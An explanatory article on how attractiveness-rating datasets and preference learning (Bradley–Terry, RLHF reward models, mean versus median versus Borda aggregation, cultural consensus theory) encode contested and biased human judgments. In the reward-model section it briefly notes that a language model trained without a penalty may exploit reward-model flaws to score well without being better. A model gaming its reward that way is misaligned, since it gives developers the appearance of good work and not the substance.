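# What attractiveness-rating datasets show about learning from contested human preferences

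## From human ratings to a trained model

Beauty.AI was a 2016 online beauty contest judged by algorithms. People of any age and from any country could enter by sending a selfie through a phone app. The organiser, Youth Laboratories, a small company with bases in Russia and Hong Kong, announced winners by age group and sex. Motherboard's *Why An AI-Judged Beauty Contest Picked Nearly All White Winners* (2016) reported 600,000 entrants and 44 winners. Six winners were Asian and the rest were white, and only one had visibly dark skin.

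Quartz's *When artificial intelligence judges a beauty contest, white people win* counts 36 white winners, while Motherboard's description implies 38. The number of entries is much less certain. Business Insider India's *Here are the winners of the first beauty contest judged by AI* (2016) reports "more than 6,000" selfies, and Digital Trends' *How a beauty contest judged by robots could one day improve your life* (2016), which draws on an interview with the company's co-founder Anastasia Georgievskaya, reports 6,000 from 119 countries. None of these reports explains the hundredfold gap between published entry counts.

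The organisers gave two causes. Konstantin Kiselev, the company's chief technology officer, told Motherboard that the photographs used for the wrinkle-detecting algorithm showed far more white people than Indian people, so the algorithm might be biased. He also said that 75% of the entrants were white Europeans, while 7% came from India and 1% from Africa. Georgievskaya emphasised the second cause, telling Cosmetics Business (*‘Racist’ result of robot-judged Beauty.AI contest causes uproar*) that some ethnic groups had sent in few entries.

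That explanation could account for most of the result. A plain lottery among the entrants would have produced about 33 white European winners out of 44, and three or four from India and Africa together. The actual number of white European winners was 36 or 38, and with so few winners overall, a difference this small could reflect either chance or a moderate bias. The comparison doesn't rule out bias in the algorithms, and Alex Zhavoronkov, the contest's chief science officer, admitted that they sometimes discarded selfies of dark-skinned people when the light was dim.

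Both causes concern who was in the photographs, not the standard of beauty. According to Business Insider India and Digital Trends, five algorithms scored entrants on wrinkles, pimples, symmetry, apparent age against real age, and likeness to a database of models and actors. No report describes any of the algorithms as trained on attractiveness ratings. Human taste still affected the scores, because people at the company chose these five measures of beauty and other people had earlier decided who got to be a model or an actor. The launch statement, *Beauty.AI Announces the First International Beauty Contest Judged by an Artificial Intelligence Jury* (2015), promised entrants an impartial opinion and a ranking within their age group, race and gender, but Business Insider India describes winners by age and gender only. Ranking each race separately would have changed the list of winners without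 any change to the algorithms.

### How judgments become a score

A more direct way to build a beauty scorer is to ask people. A researcher gathers photographs and recruits a group of raters, called the rater pool, who each score faces, say from 1 to 5. An aggregation rule, most often the mean, combines the scores for each photograph into one number, the label. The researcher then trains a neural network to predict the labels from the photographs. The training program measures the gap between the network's output for a photograph and its label, adjusts the network's internal weights to shrink that gap, and repeats this many thousands of times.

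The result is a face-scoring model, which produces a number for any face, including faces that no rater saw. Training uses one label per face rather than the individual scores, so a face that every rater scored 3 gets the same label as a face that half the raters scored 1 and half scored 5.

The label also depends on whom the researcher asked. Danner, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Ethically Aligned Deep Learning*, collected scores for the same Asian and European faces from Chinese annotators and from German students and their relatives. The Germans scored European women higher, while the Chinese scored Asian women higher. A network trained on either group's labels reproduced that group's preference. The paper's best network reached a correlation of 0.96 with the human labels on a standard benchmark, but that correlation measures how closely the network's scores track the labels, including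 any bias in them. A model that copied the raters' bias exactly would therefore score higher than one that corrected it.

The trained model's predictions can be used to rank people, for example in a contest or an app, to filter a collection by removing low-scoring pictures, or to train another system, which then indirectly learns the raters' standard. Training a model on human ratings or choices so that it predicts or produces what people prefer is called preference learning.

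### Rating and comparing

Two common ways to collect people's preferences are rating and pairwise comparison. In rating, a person sees one item and gives it a number, or just a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In pairwise comparison, a person sees two items and picks the better one.

Ratings are quick and easy to collect in bulk, but many good items may all get the maximum score and become indistinguishable, as *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) points out. Comparisons take more effort, since the rater has to keep two items in mind, but they separate close items better. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) describes the same trade-off, and *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) finds that a fine-grained ranking takes significantly fewer comparisons than ratings.

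Raters vary in leniency, the tendency to score all faces high or low. Asking raters to choose between two faces cancels leniency, because a generous rater who would give both faces a 5 still has to pick one. But the choice doesn't show how attractive the rater finds either face, since they may find both beautiful or neither.

Turning comparisons into scores takes a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out in a survey of its use with language models. It gives every item a hidden score $s$ and assumes that the chance of someone preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

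$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If two items have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring item about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make people's actual choices most probable. These probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten points to every item doesn't change them.

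Suppose 100 people compare two faces and 73 choose the first. The fitted gap between the faces' scores is about 1. It would be the same whether all 100 people were unsure and happened to split that way, or 73 firmly preferred the first face and 27 firmly preferred the second. The formula models disagreement as noise and cannot represent groups with opposing preferences.

Fageot and colleagues propose collecting both ratings and comparisons. They treat a rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary item at a threshold, which their method estimates from the data. In their simulations, combining the two worked better than using either alone when the order of the top items mattered most and the method focused comparisons on those items. The simulations assume that each item has one true score, an assumption that is in doubt for faces.

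The choice between the two formats affects the labels as well as the cost. For *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored chatbot answers from 1 to 7, one at a time in one round and two at a time in another. The researchers then used the scores to determine which answer in each pair was rated higher. The two rounds were inconsistent in 58% of 500 comparisons. The researchers suggest that people attend to different qualities when they see answers side by side. Ratings of faces may behave differently from ratings of text, but the result is a reason not to treat a label as a measurement of some fixed quantity inside the rater.

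### Reward models

A reward model is trained to score outputs as people would. Developers use it to rank or filter another model's outputs, or to train that model. Its best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training chatbots. Lambert (2025) describes three steps in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to respond to users' questions. They then collect human preferences between its answers and train a reward model on those preferences. Finally, they have the language model generate answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

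Liu and colleagues describe the training in more detail. The reward model is often a language model whose final layer is replaced by one that outputs a single number. Developers train it on pairs of answers with the Bradley–Terry formula above. In the last step, they train the original language model to maximise the average reward minus a penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its earlier behaviour. Without the penalty, the language model may learn to give answers that exploit flaws in the reward model and score well without being better.

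RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches the model the form of a conversation, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. He says preference training mostly teaches style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify". So developers rely most on human preferences for tasks without checkable answers, where people have the most room to disagree.

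Image generators, which make pictures from a text prompt, depend on reward models too. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes developers using them to filter images, compare generators, fine-tune a generator, and pick the best of several pictures made from one prompt. The human data behind these models comes in a mix of formats. PickScore's data comes from users of a web app who chose the picture they preferred. For ImageReward, annotators first rated pictures on fidelity, harmlessness and match to the prompt, and then ranked them. For HPS, annotators ranked groups of pictures by quality and match to the prompt. None of these people were asked about the looks of the people shown, but their choices can still reflect tastes in looks. In their audit, Abdel Magid and colleagues found scores that vary with the race of the person in the picture.

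A face-scoring model is similar to these systems but smaller and unusually easy to understand, because it makes one judgment about one kind of image and psychologists have studied that judgment for decades.

### Contested judgments

A contested judgment is one on which informed people stably disagree and no outside fact settles the matter. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives invented examples that show why each part of this definition is needed. In the first, someone marks the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is as true one day and false another, which is a slip. In the second, two people check the claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures, and one says true both times while the other says false both times. Their disagreement is stable, but the second person lacks medical knowledge, and medicine can settle the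 question. In the third, two people read the sentence "You're being ridiculous," and one calls it offensive both times while the other calls it inoffensive both times. This judgment is contested because neither person has slipped and no outside fact can settle it.

In symbols, Chew and colleagues write the answer that person $i$ holds to be right for item $j$ as

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

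where $\mu_j$ is the part that the population shares and $\delta_{ij}$ is that person's own stable departure from it. Slips and distraction come on top.

When raters are asked whether there is a cat in a picture, $\delta_{ij}$ is zero or close to it. Some may miss a cat behind a curtain, but someone could check whether it is there, and a majority vote is a sensible way to find out if most raters can see it. Attractiveness has no comparable fact to check. The mean score of a face accurately describes what a pool of raters said on average, but no photograph or measurement could show that the raters who scored it lower were wrong.

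Offensiveness is close to attractiveness in this respect, although it leaves more room for argument, because people can learn what a word means to those it targets and change their minds. Helpfulness mixes fact and taste. Liu and colleagues reproduce an exchange in which a user asks two chatbots who the president of South Africa is. One names Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and the user should check a recent source. The user preferred the second answer. Its greater accuracy is a matter of fact, but some readers will appreciate the added caution and others will find it tiresome. The preference label records a single choice and doesn't separate accuracy from caution.

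Raters may disagree because their tastes differ or because some of them were careless, and one round of labels can't show how much each contributed. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a set of chatbot conversations, and all five agreed on only about 25% of the data points. To separate taste from carelessness in the rest, researchers have to ask the same people to label the same turns again.

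Chew and colleagues had such data from four people, who judged for 500 items whether one sentence follows from another and reviewed the pooled answers two months later. When the analysis counted any departure from the consensus as an error, most of the systematic variation was between items (a variance of 0.55, against 0.09 between people). When it counted only those of their own answers that people later rejected as errors, the variation was between people instead (1.41, against 0.00 between items). Four people are too few to estimate the 1.41 precisely. Still, disagreement seemed to come from hard questions under one standard and from differences between people under the other, even in a logic task, where one might expect a single right answer.

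Measures of disagreement can't detect a bias that most raters share. Colorism, the unequal treatment or valuation of people by skin tone, including within one racial group, can be such a bias. It overlaps with racism but needs to be measured separately, because a contest could choose winners from every race in proportion and still choose the lightest-skinned members of each. If most raters prefer lighter skin, that preference shifts the mean rating, and their agreement makes the labels look more reliable.

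An average can therefore go wrong in two ways. It can erase the views of a minority whose taste differs. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) raises this danger for hate-speech detection, where models trained on aggregated labels may reproduce a majority perspective. An average can also precisely preserve a prejudice that the majority and minority share. Yet people do agree about faces to some extent, and for some purposes a population's average opinion is exactly what one wants to know. The question is when the average of human judgments is a sound target for a model, and when training on it applies one group's standard to everyone the model later scores.

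## What averaging does when people disagree

Averaging removes some differences between raters and conceals others. Which of the two happens depends on where a difference comes from, so it helps to split a single rating into parts. When rater $i$ scores face $j$ on occasion $k$, the rating is

$$r_{ijk} = m + f_j + \ell_i + t_{ij} + e_{ijk}$$

Here $m$ is the mean of all ratings, and $f_j$ is how far above or below that mean the population as a whole rates this face. $\ell_i$ is the rater's leniency, $t_{ij}$ is the rater's particular liking for this face, and $e_{ijk}$ is noise, such as a slip or a passing mood. Differences in $f_j$ between faces are shared taste, and differences in $t_{ij}$ are private taste.

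Suppose the overall mean rating is 4 and a certain face averages 1 point above that. One rater tends to score faces half a point high, likes this face 2 points less than most people do, and adds another half point because of a good mood. The rating is 4 + 1 + 0.5 − 2 + 0.5 = 4, which looks like a neutral rating of an average face, although the face is above average and the rater dislikes it.

The label averages these parts over all the raters. Noise cancels as the pool grows, because upward and downward errors balance out. If the same people score every face, their average leniency shifts every label by the same amount and leaves the order of the faces unchanged. If each face goes to a different handful of raters, a face that happens to get generous ones receives a higher label. Even with a single pool, strict raters lower every label, which matters if a system uses a fixed cut-off, such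 as discarding pictures below 4. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, therefore distinguish consistency, which is enough for ranking faces, from absolute agreement, which a cut-off requires.

Averaging shrinks private taste at the same rate as noise, and the label looks the same whichever of the two caused the spread. This improves the measurement when the spread is noise, but discards real information about the raters when it is taste. Private taste also averages to zero only over the population that defines $f_j$. If the raters come from a different population, their private tastes may not cancel out, and the remainder becomes part of the label. This is one way to describe why the Chinese and German raters gave the same faces different averages.

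*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* separates taste from noise by collecting repeat ratings from the same people and fitting a statistical model with terms for judges, pictures, sessions and each pairing of these. Most research on faces has skipped this step. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* notes that the traditional analysis aggregates people's judgments and so keeps only what they share.

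### Mean or median

A model trained on individual ratings can still learn their average, because minimising squared error has the same effect as averaging the ratings beforehand. Suppose five people score a face 2, 2, 3, 7 and 7 on a ten-point scale, and the model has to give one number $c$. Training with squared error minimises $\sum_i (r_i - c)^2$, where $r_i$ is each person's score. The slope of this sum is $-2\sum_i (r_i - c)$, which is zero when $c$ is the mean, 4.2.

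With absolute error, training minimises $\sum_i |r_i - c|$ instead. Moving $c$ up a small step increases the error by that step for every rating below $c$ and reduces it by the same amount for every rating above. The total is therefore smallest at the median, 3, where the ratings above and below balance. If the two admirers raise their scores from 7 to 9, the mean rises to 5 and the median stays at 3.

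*Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) applies this rule to forecasting and recommends that whoever sets a prediction task should state either the error measure or the kind of average they want. Squared error was the most popular measure in academic forecasting when *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) reviewed the practice. A developer who uses squared error out of habit has chosen to aggregate by taking the mean.

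Keeping every individual rating in the training data doesn't change this. For $n$ ratings with mean $\bar r$,

$$\sum_i (r_i - c)^2 = n(c - \bar r)^2 + \sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

The last term measures the disagreement, but the model can't affect it because it doesn't depend on $c$. Training on sixty separate scores for a face pulls the model towards the same number as training on their mean. If a dataset contains only means, training with absolute error can't recover the median of the ratings. Training instead pulls the model towards the median of the mean ratings among faces it can't tell apart.

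### Stable labels and weak agreement

Researchers often defend an averaged label by pointing to the reliability of the mean: how closely the average from one set of raters would match the average from another set drawn from the same population. The Spearman–Brown formula calculates it from the typical correlation $r$ between two raters and the number of raters $n$:

$$R_n = \frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

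A correlation of 0.35 between two raters is weak, since one rater's scores account for only about 12% of the variation in the other's. Yet the mean of 60 such raters has a reliability of 21/21.65, or 0.97. Seventeen are enough for a reliability above 0.9, and 60 raters who correlate at only 0.1 still reach 0.87.

The decomposition explains why. Leniency doesn't affect correlations, so $r$ is the share of the remaining variation in one person's ratings that comes from shared taste, here 35%. The other 65% is private taste and noise. Averaging 60 people's ratings divides that 65% by 60 and leaves the shared 35% unchanged, so shared taste's share of the variation in the average is 0.35/(0.35 + 0.65/60), which is again 0.97.

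The formula can't separate private taste from inconsistency within the 65%. Suppose each rater scores the faces twice. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.7, half of the raters' stable taste is private. If they correlate at only 0.35, the raters have no private taste, and the whole 65% is inconsistency. The reliability of the mean is 0.97 in both cases. Even a perfect copy of the population's mean would correlate at only 0.59, the square root of 0.35, with a typical person's own ratings.

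Real ratings show the same gap. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, people rated the beauty of a standard set of images, and researchers repeatedly split the raters into random halves. The two halves' averages correlated at 0.976, but individual raters correlated with one another at only 0.40 on average. For about 5% of people, the average correlation with others was below 0.2.

Psychologists usually report agreement about faces as Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of raters even if agreement between them stays fixed. Kramer and colleagues explain that a high alpha means the average rating is a good estimate of the population's average, not that people share a standard. Honekopp (2006) argued in *Once more* that experts had misread alpha and given the impression that standards of beauty are largely shared. Later experiments found that a substantial part of the stable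 variation in ratings is particular to individual raters.

### Two groups and two faces

Private taste need not be scattered evenly over individuals. It can also follow group lines, and then the choice of aggregation rule decides which group's favourite comes first. Suppose everyone in group A scores face X 7 and face Y 5, and everyone in group B scores X 4 and Y 8. Let $p$ be the share of raters who belong to A. The mean score of X is $7p + 4(1-p)$ and that of Y is $5p + 8(1-p)$, so X has the higher mean only if

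$$7p + 4(1-p) > 5p + 8(1-p), \quad \text{that is, if } p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

X wins a majority vote when $p$ is above 1/2, but Y has the higher mean until $p$ reaches 2/3. At $p = 0.6$, X wins the vote by 60 to 40, while Y has the higher mean, 6.2 against 5.8. The median also favors X, since the middle rater belongs to A and scores X 7 and Y 5. Two developers with the same ratings could therefore train models that rank these faces in opposite orders, only because one used squared error and the other absolute error.

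The rules differ because the mean counts the size of each preference. Group B's gap between the faces is 4 points and group A's is 2, so a rater from B has twice the influence on the order. That is reasonable if B's members care twice as much, but they may just use more of the scale. If they expressed those same feelings with scores of 5 and 7, X would have the higher mean, 6.2 against 5.8. The ratings alone can't show which explanation is correct, because a rating scale has no fixed unit. Rescaling every rater's scores to the same spread removes differences in habit, but it also removes any real differences in strength of feeling.

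### Comparisons and the Borda count

Pairwise comparison avoids the problem of scale use, but fitting the Bradley–Terry model to people's choices also applies an aggregation rule, one that is harder to see. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what this rule is when raters differ in ways the model has no access to, which they call hidden context. The rater's identity is one example, because developers usually pool everyone's choices without names.

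They proved that the fitted scores rank items by their Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting reformer. An item's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another item. For $N$ items,

$$B(a) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, the number of wins that the model predicts for an item equals the number it actually has:

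$$\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_a - s_b)}} = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

An item with a higher score has more predicted wins. Since predicted and actual wins match, ranking items by score gives the same order as ranking them by the share of comparisons they win. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, all pairs are compared equally often, and the model can give each item any score.

With only two faces, the Borda count is a majority vote, and X beats Y at $p = 0.6$. We then add a third face, Z, which group A scores 3 and group B scores 6.

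| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from group A (60% of raters) | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Score from group B (40% of raters) | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Mean score | 5.8 | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| Median score | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Majority contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Borda count | 60% | 70% | 20% |

Y now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. Everyone prefers Y to Z, while only 60% prefer X to Y and only 60% prefer X to Z. The fitted Bradley–Terry scores are about 1.24 for X, 1.55 for Y and 0 for Z, which imply that 42% of people would choose X over Y, when 60% actually do. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example with five people and three colours, in which red comes first although three of the five prefer blue to both other colours.

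The ranking of two faces can depend on which other faces are in the dataset. Halpern and colleagues discuss a version of this problem in which the number of near-copies of an item in a collection changes the scores. They also say that the Borda count tends to rank items that most people find acceptable above items that some love and others dislike. For faces, this would favour inoffensive looks.

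Many developers reduce the choices on each pair to a single majority label before fitting the model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the rule from Borda to Copeland, which ranks items by the number of majority contests they win, and X comes first again. How developers collect comparisons also matters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that training on human feedback respects pairwise majorities, assuming a single person judges each comparison.

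A model fitted to individual ratings with squared error learns the mean, but Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of the means from comparisons alone. In the two-face example, if group B had given Y a 5 instead of an 8, its members would still have chosen Y over X every time. The comparisons would be identical, but X would have the higher mean, 5.8 against 5.0.

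Ignoring how strongly people feel can do harm. In an example from the same paper, a company trains a chatbot that advises on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. That spares most users a small annoyance but seriously harms a few. However, the authors also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Apart from some unusual cases, the mean and Borda count rank items in the same order if opinions are spread around the average in the same way for every item, a condition that fails when some faces divide people more than others.

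The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport. In the three-face example, group A could pretend to like Y least. Y's Borda count would fall to 40%, and X, the group's real favourite, would win with 60%. Developers also can't easily find out that groups A and B exist. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify hidden types of rater, however many there are, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more items.

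Real reward models also depart from the ideal case because they calculate scores from an item's features, so they can't give every item any score they like. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show that a trained model may therefore score B above A even though every voter prefers A. This can happen if A and B are nearly identical, so that ordering them wrongly adds little to the training loss, while disputes over other pairs determine which features count. They prove that the problem can persist in more flexible models, including polynomial formulas of any fixed degree and small neural networks of any fixed width from two units up, if the size of their weights is limited. They could rule it out for simple linear models under idealised conditions, including comparisons spread evenly over all directions in the space of features.

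### Three readings of an average

Whether to use a mean, a median or a Borda count depends on what the result is for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) gives three possible reasons for a developer to defer to raters. Raters may extend the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time for. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a system behaves. An average of ratings can therefore be an estimate of a fact, a description of a population or a collective decision. When raters merely extend the developer's judgment, the average is an estimate of a fact, namely what the developer would have said.

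People can only estimate something that has a true answer, such as a stranger's age. The classic argument for trusting a group in such cases is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose voters choose between two answers, each voter has the same chance above 50% of being right, and their errors are independent. Then the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

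Independence is the weak point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that voters who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, language and ways of thinking. Raters who work alone at home have often seen the same films and advertisements. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of $\rho$, and each rater's error has variance $\sigma^2$, the error of the mean has variance

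$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Adding raters shrinks the second term but not the first. With $\rho = 0.1$, a million raters do no better than ten independent ones. Condorcet's theorem also requires a correct answer, which the encyclopedia notes that judgments of taste may not have, so the theorem can't show that a mean rating is a face's true attractiveness.

A description of a population doesn't need a right answer. It only has to report what people think, as a poll does, so disagreement is part of the finding. Coyne points out that agreement between raters is therefore not a suitable quality check here. Removing raters because they differ from the rest would distort the poll, though it may be sensible when there is a right answer.

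A description also needs a representative sample. Suppose a population is 60% group A, but the rater pool is 70% A because its members were easier to recruit. Y has the higher mean in the population, but X has the higher mean in the pool, 6.1 against 5.9. Adding more raters from the same source would make this wrong order more stable. A good description also has to name its population. "People in this country gave this face a mean of 6.1" is a weaker claim than "this face is a 6.1", and it doesn't imply that anyone should be ranked by the number.

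A collective decision settles what a system will do despite disagreement, and it needs a fair procedure. Coyne argues that a lone rater has no authority over anyone, but that a random, representative group might, if the developer agrees to be bound by it. One reason for losers to accept majority rule is that they will win on other occasions, but a minority with different taste may lose on every face where it disagrees with the majority. Fairness may then call for giving such groups extra weight, which Coyne says both the evidence and authority models can support.

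Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a group choice, can show which properties each voting rule has. Choosing a rule also requires a view about which properties matter. The theory doesn't settle who gets a vote either, and the people whose faces a system scores have a larger stake in the outcome than most raters.

The question put to raters should match the purpose. "How attractive do you find this face?" suits a description of tastes, while "Would most people find this face attractive?" asks each rater to estimate other people's tastes. Neither question asks what an app or a search engine should do with the face, so treating the answers as a collective decision gives them a meaning the raters may not have intended.

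### Testing for a shared standard

Before averaging ratings, researchers can check whether the raters share a single standard. The best-known method, cultural consensus theory, comes from anthropology. A field worker who asks villagers about plants or diseases may know neither the right answers nor which villagers are well informed. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) showed how to estimate both from the pattern of agreement among the villagers' answers. The theory assumes that every question has one correct answer for the whole group, that people answer independently, and that any given person is equally likely to know the answer to each question.

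Let $D_i$ be the probability that person $i$ knows an answer, and suppose people who don't know guess among $L$ options. Two people give the same answer if both know it, and otherwise only by luck:

$$P(\text{match}) = D_i D_j + \frac{1 - D_i D_j}{L}$$

Each pair of people provides one such equation, so three or more people give enough equations to estimate everyone's $D$. The method then infers the answers, giving more weight to people with a high $D$. If the assumptions hold, a single factor, knowledge of the common answers, explains the whole pattern of agreement. In a factor analysis of the matches, the first factor should then be several times as large as the second, with a positive value for every person.

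Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions. The method's estimates of how much each student knew correlated at 0.93 with their actual scores, and it recovered 39 of the 40 correct answers. It failed on whether the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, which most students wrongly believed.

They then applied it to beliefs about 27 diseases in a Guatemalan town. People there shared one view of which diseases are contagious, and the first factor explained 69% of the variation and the second 8%. On whether a disease needs "hot" or "cold" medicine, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people had negative values on the first factor. They concluded that people had no common belief about this. Their rule of thumb is that the assumptions probably fail when the average correlation between people is much below 0.3.

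Groups A and B show why reliability can't replace this test. On faces X, Y and Z, ratings from two people in the same group correlate perfectly, while ratings from two people in different groups correlate at −0.5. If 60% of raters are in group A, the average correlation between two random raters is 0.28, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the mean of 60 raters a reliability of 0.96. A consensus analysis would reveal the negative correlations, which, under the theory, can't occur within a single culture.

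The method doesn't transfer to attractiveness without changes. The formal model handles only categorical answers, although *Cultural consensus theory*, a guide to its use, describes an informal version with fewer assumptions. Romney and colleagues also wrote that "preference" data would need other models. In their model, someone who departs from the consensus has a low $D$, which represents ignorance, and so gets less weight. That makes sense for plant names, but for faces it would treat unusual taste as a lack of knowledge. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) extends the theory to allow different subsets of people to hold incompatible standards, each with its own set of answers.

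Even a clear pass shows only that people share a standard. ASU News' *Fat stigma goes global, anthropologists say* reports on anthropologists who used consensus analysis to study beliefs about body weight in a range of countries. They found a common set of ideas across cultures, including the idea that obesity results from personal weakness, and every sample showed some stigma against fat people. Colorism could also pass the test. If nearly all raters rated darker faces lower, the analysis would find one strong factor with positive values and would score the few raters who didn't share the prejudice as the least competent judges.

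## What the rating datasets record

The meaning of a label depends on how the dataset's team made it. Few public datasets contain attractiveness ratings. According to *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026), the two most widely used are CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, and SCUT-FBP5500, from South China University of Technology. The table compares them with three others: SCUT-FBP, an earlier dataset from the same university; MEBeauty, which covers six ethnic groups; and AHEAD, which comes from an experiment on beauty filters.

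| Dataset | Faces | Raters | What they judged | Scale | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCUT-FBP | 500 Asian women | 75 people, about 70 per face | Beauty of the face | 1–5 | Mean |
| SCUT-FBP5500 | 4,000 Asian and 1,500 Caucasian men and women | 60 volunteers, all of them for every face | Beauty of the face | 1–5 | Mean |
| MEBeauty | About 2,500 faces from six ethnic groups | 593 people, about 28 per face | Attractiveness of the face | 1–10 | Mean after removing leniency |
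| CelebA | 202,599 photographs of about 10,000 celebrities | A labelling company, by one account using 50 people | Whether the tag "attractive" applies | Yes or no | The tag |
| AHEAD | 462 people, each with and without a beauty filter | 2,748 people, about 30 per picture | How attractive the person is | 1–7 | Median |

### Faces and raters

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2015) built the smallest dataset, *SCUT-FBP*, from front-on portraits with neutral expressions, simple backgrounds and no accessories, so that little except the face would affect the scores. They deliberately included a higher share of beautiful faces than a random sample of women would contain, to give a model enough of them to learn from. This choice probably makes the raters look more consistent. Scores varied most for faces with a mean between 2.5 and 3.5 and least near the ends of the scale, partly because a mean close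 to 5 leaves little room for disagreement.

*SCUT-FBP5500* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2018) added men, Caucasian faces and ages from 15 to 60. The raters were much less varied. They were 60 volunteers aged 18 to 27, whom the paper describes as Asian. The label on a middle-aged Caucasian man therefore records how attractive a group of young Asian adults found him. Since Chinese and German raters gave the same faces different average ratings in the study by Danner and colleagues, a German pool might have produced different labels for the 1,500 Caucasian faces. A model can learn from the dataset how this pool rates Caucasian faces, but the dataset has no ratings by Caucasians to learn from.

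The volunteers also scored Asian women, Asian men, Caucasian women and Caucasian men as separate sets. If they compared each face with others in its set, a 4 for an Asian woman and a 4 for a Caucasian man may not mean the same thing. A model trained on all 5,500 faces treats the two scores as equal.

AHEAD has the same imbalance between faces and raters. Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *What is beautiful is still good*, chose 25 men and 25 women from each of six categories (Asian, Black, Indian, Latino, mixed-race and White), then added 162 White faces spread evenly over three age groups. The total is 462 people, although Gulati's *Datasets* gives 472. Of the 2,748 raters, 2,291 were White, and 94% lived in the United Kingdom, the United States or Canada. All had to be native English speakers, and people with dyslexia or a mental health condition could not take part. Wei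 and colleagues call AHEAD the only attractiveness dataset they know of that is diverse in age, gender and race. That description arguably fits MEBeauty too, and in AHEAD it applies only to the people pictured.

For *Facial Attractiveness Prediction in Live Streaming*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) recruited 14 women and 6 men to rate 10,000 faces from a live-streaming platform. They based this ratio on the platform's customers, so the ratings have a defined target population, as a good poll does. But six men are a small sample of the male customers, and matching the sex ratio doesn't ensure that the raters resemble the customers in age, income or taste.

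### Questions, scales and tags

AHEAD's raters each saw ten faces and answered questions of the form "How [trait term] is this person?" on a slider from 1 to 7. The traits included intelligence and trustworthiness as well as attractiveness. Each face's label is the median of about 30 answers, which can only be a whole or half number, so many faces have the same label. Wei and colleagues reduced the scale further, to low, medium and high, before training their models on it.

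Five of the ten pictures each rater saw in AHEAD had been through a beauty filter, and the researchers didn't tell the raters. The filter typically raised a face's median score by 1 point. AHEAD therefore has two labels for each person, one for the original picture and one for the filtered picture, rather than a single score for the person. CelebA also labels individual pictures, with about 20 per celebrity.

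CelebA's yes-or-no tag discards more information than AHEAD's median does. Someone who finds a face slightly attractive and someone who finds it stunning both choose yes. Two raters who would rank every face in the same order can still disagree about the tag if one has a lower threshold for "attractive". For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), two annotators independently tagged 1,000 images. They disagreed about "attractive" on 377 images and about sideburns on 105, whereas tagging by coin toss would produce about 500 disagreements for either attribute.

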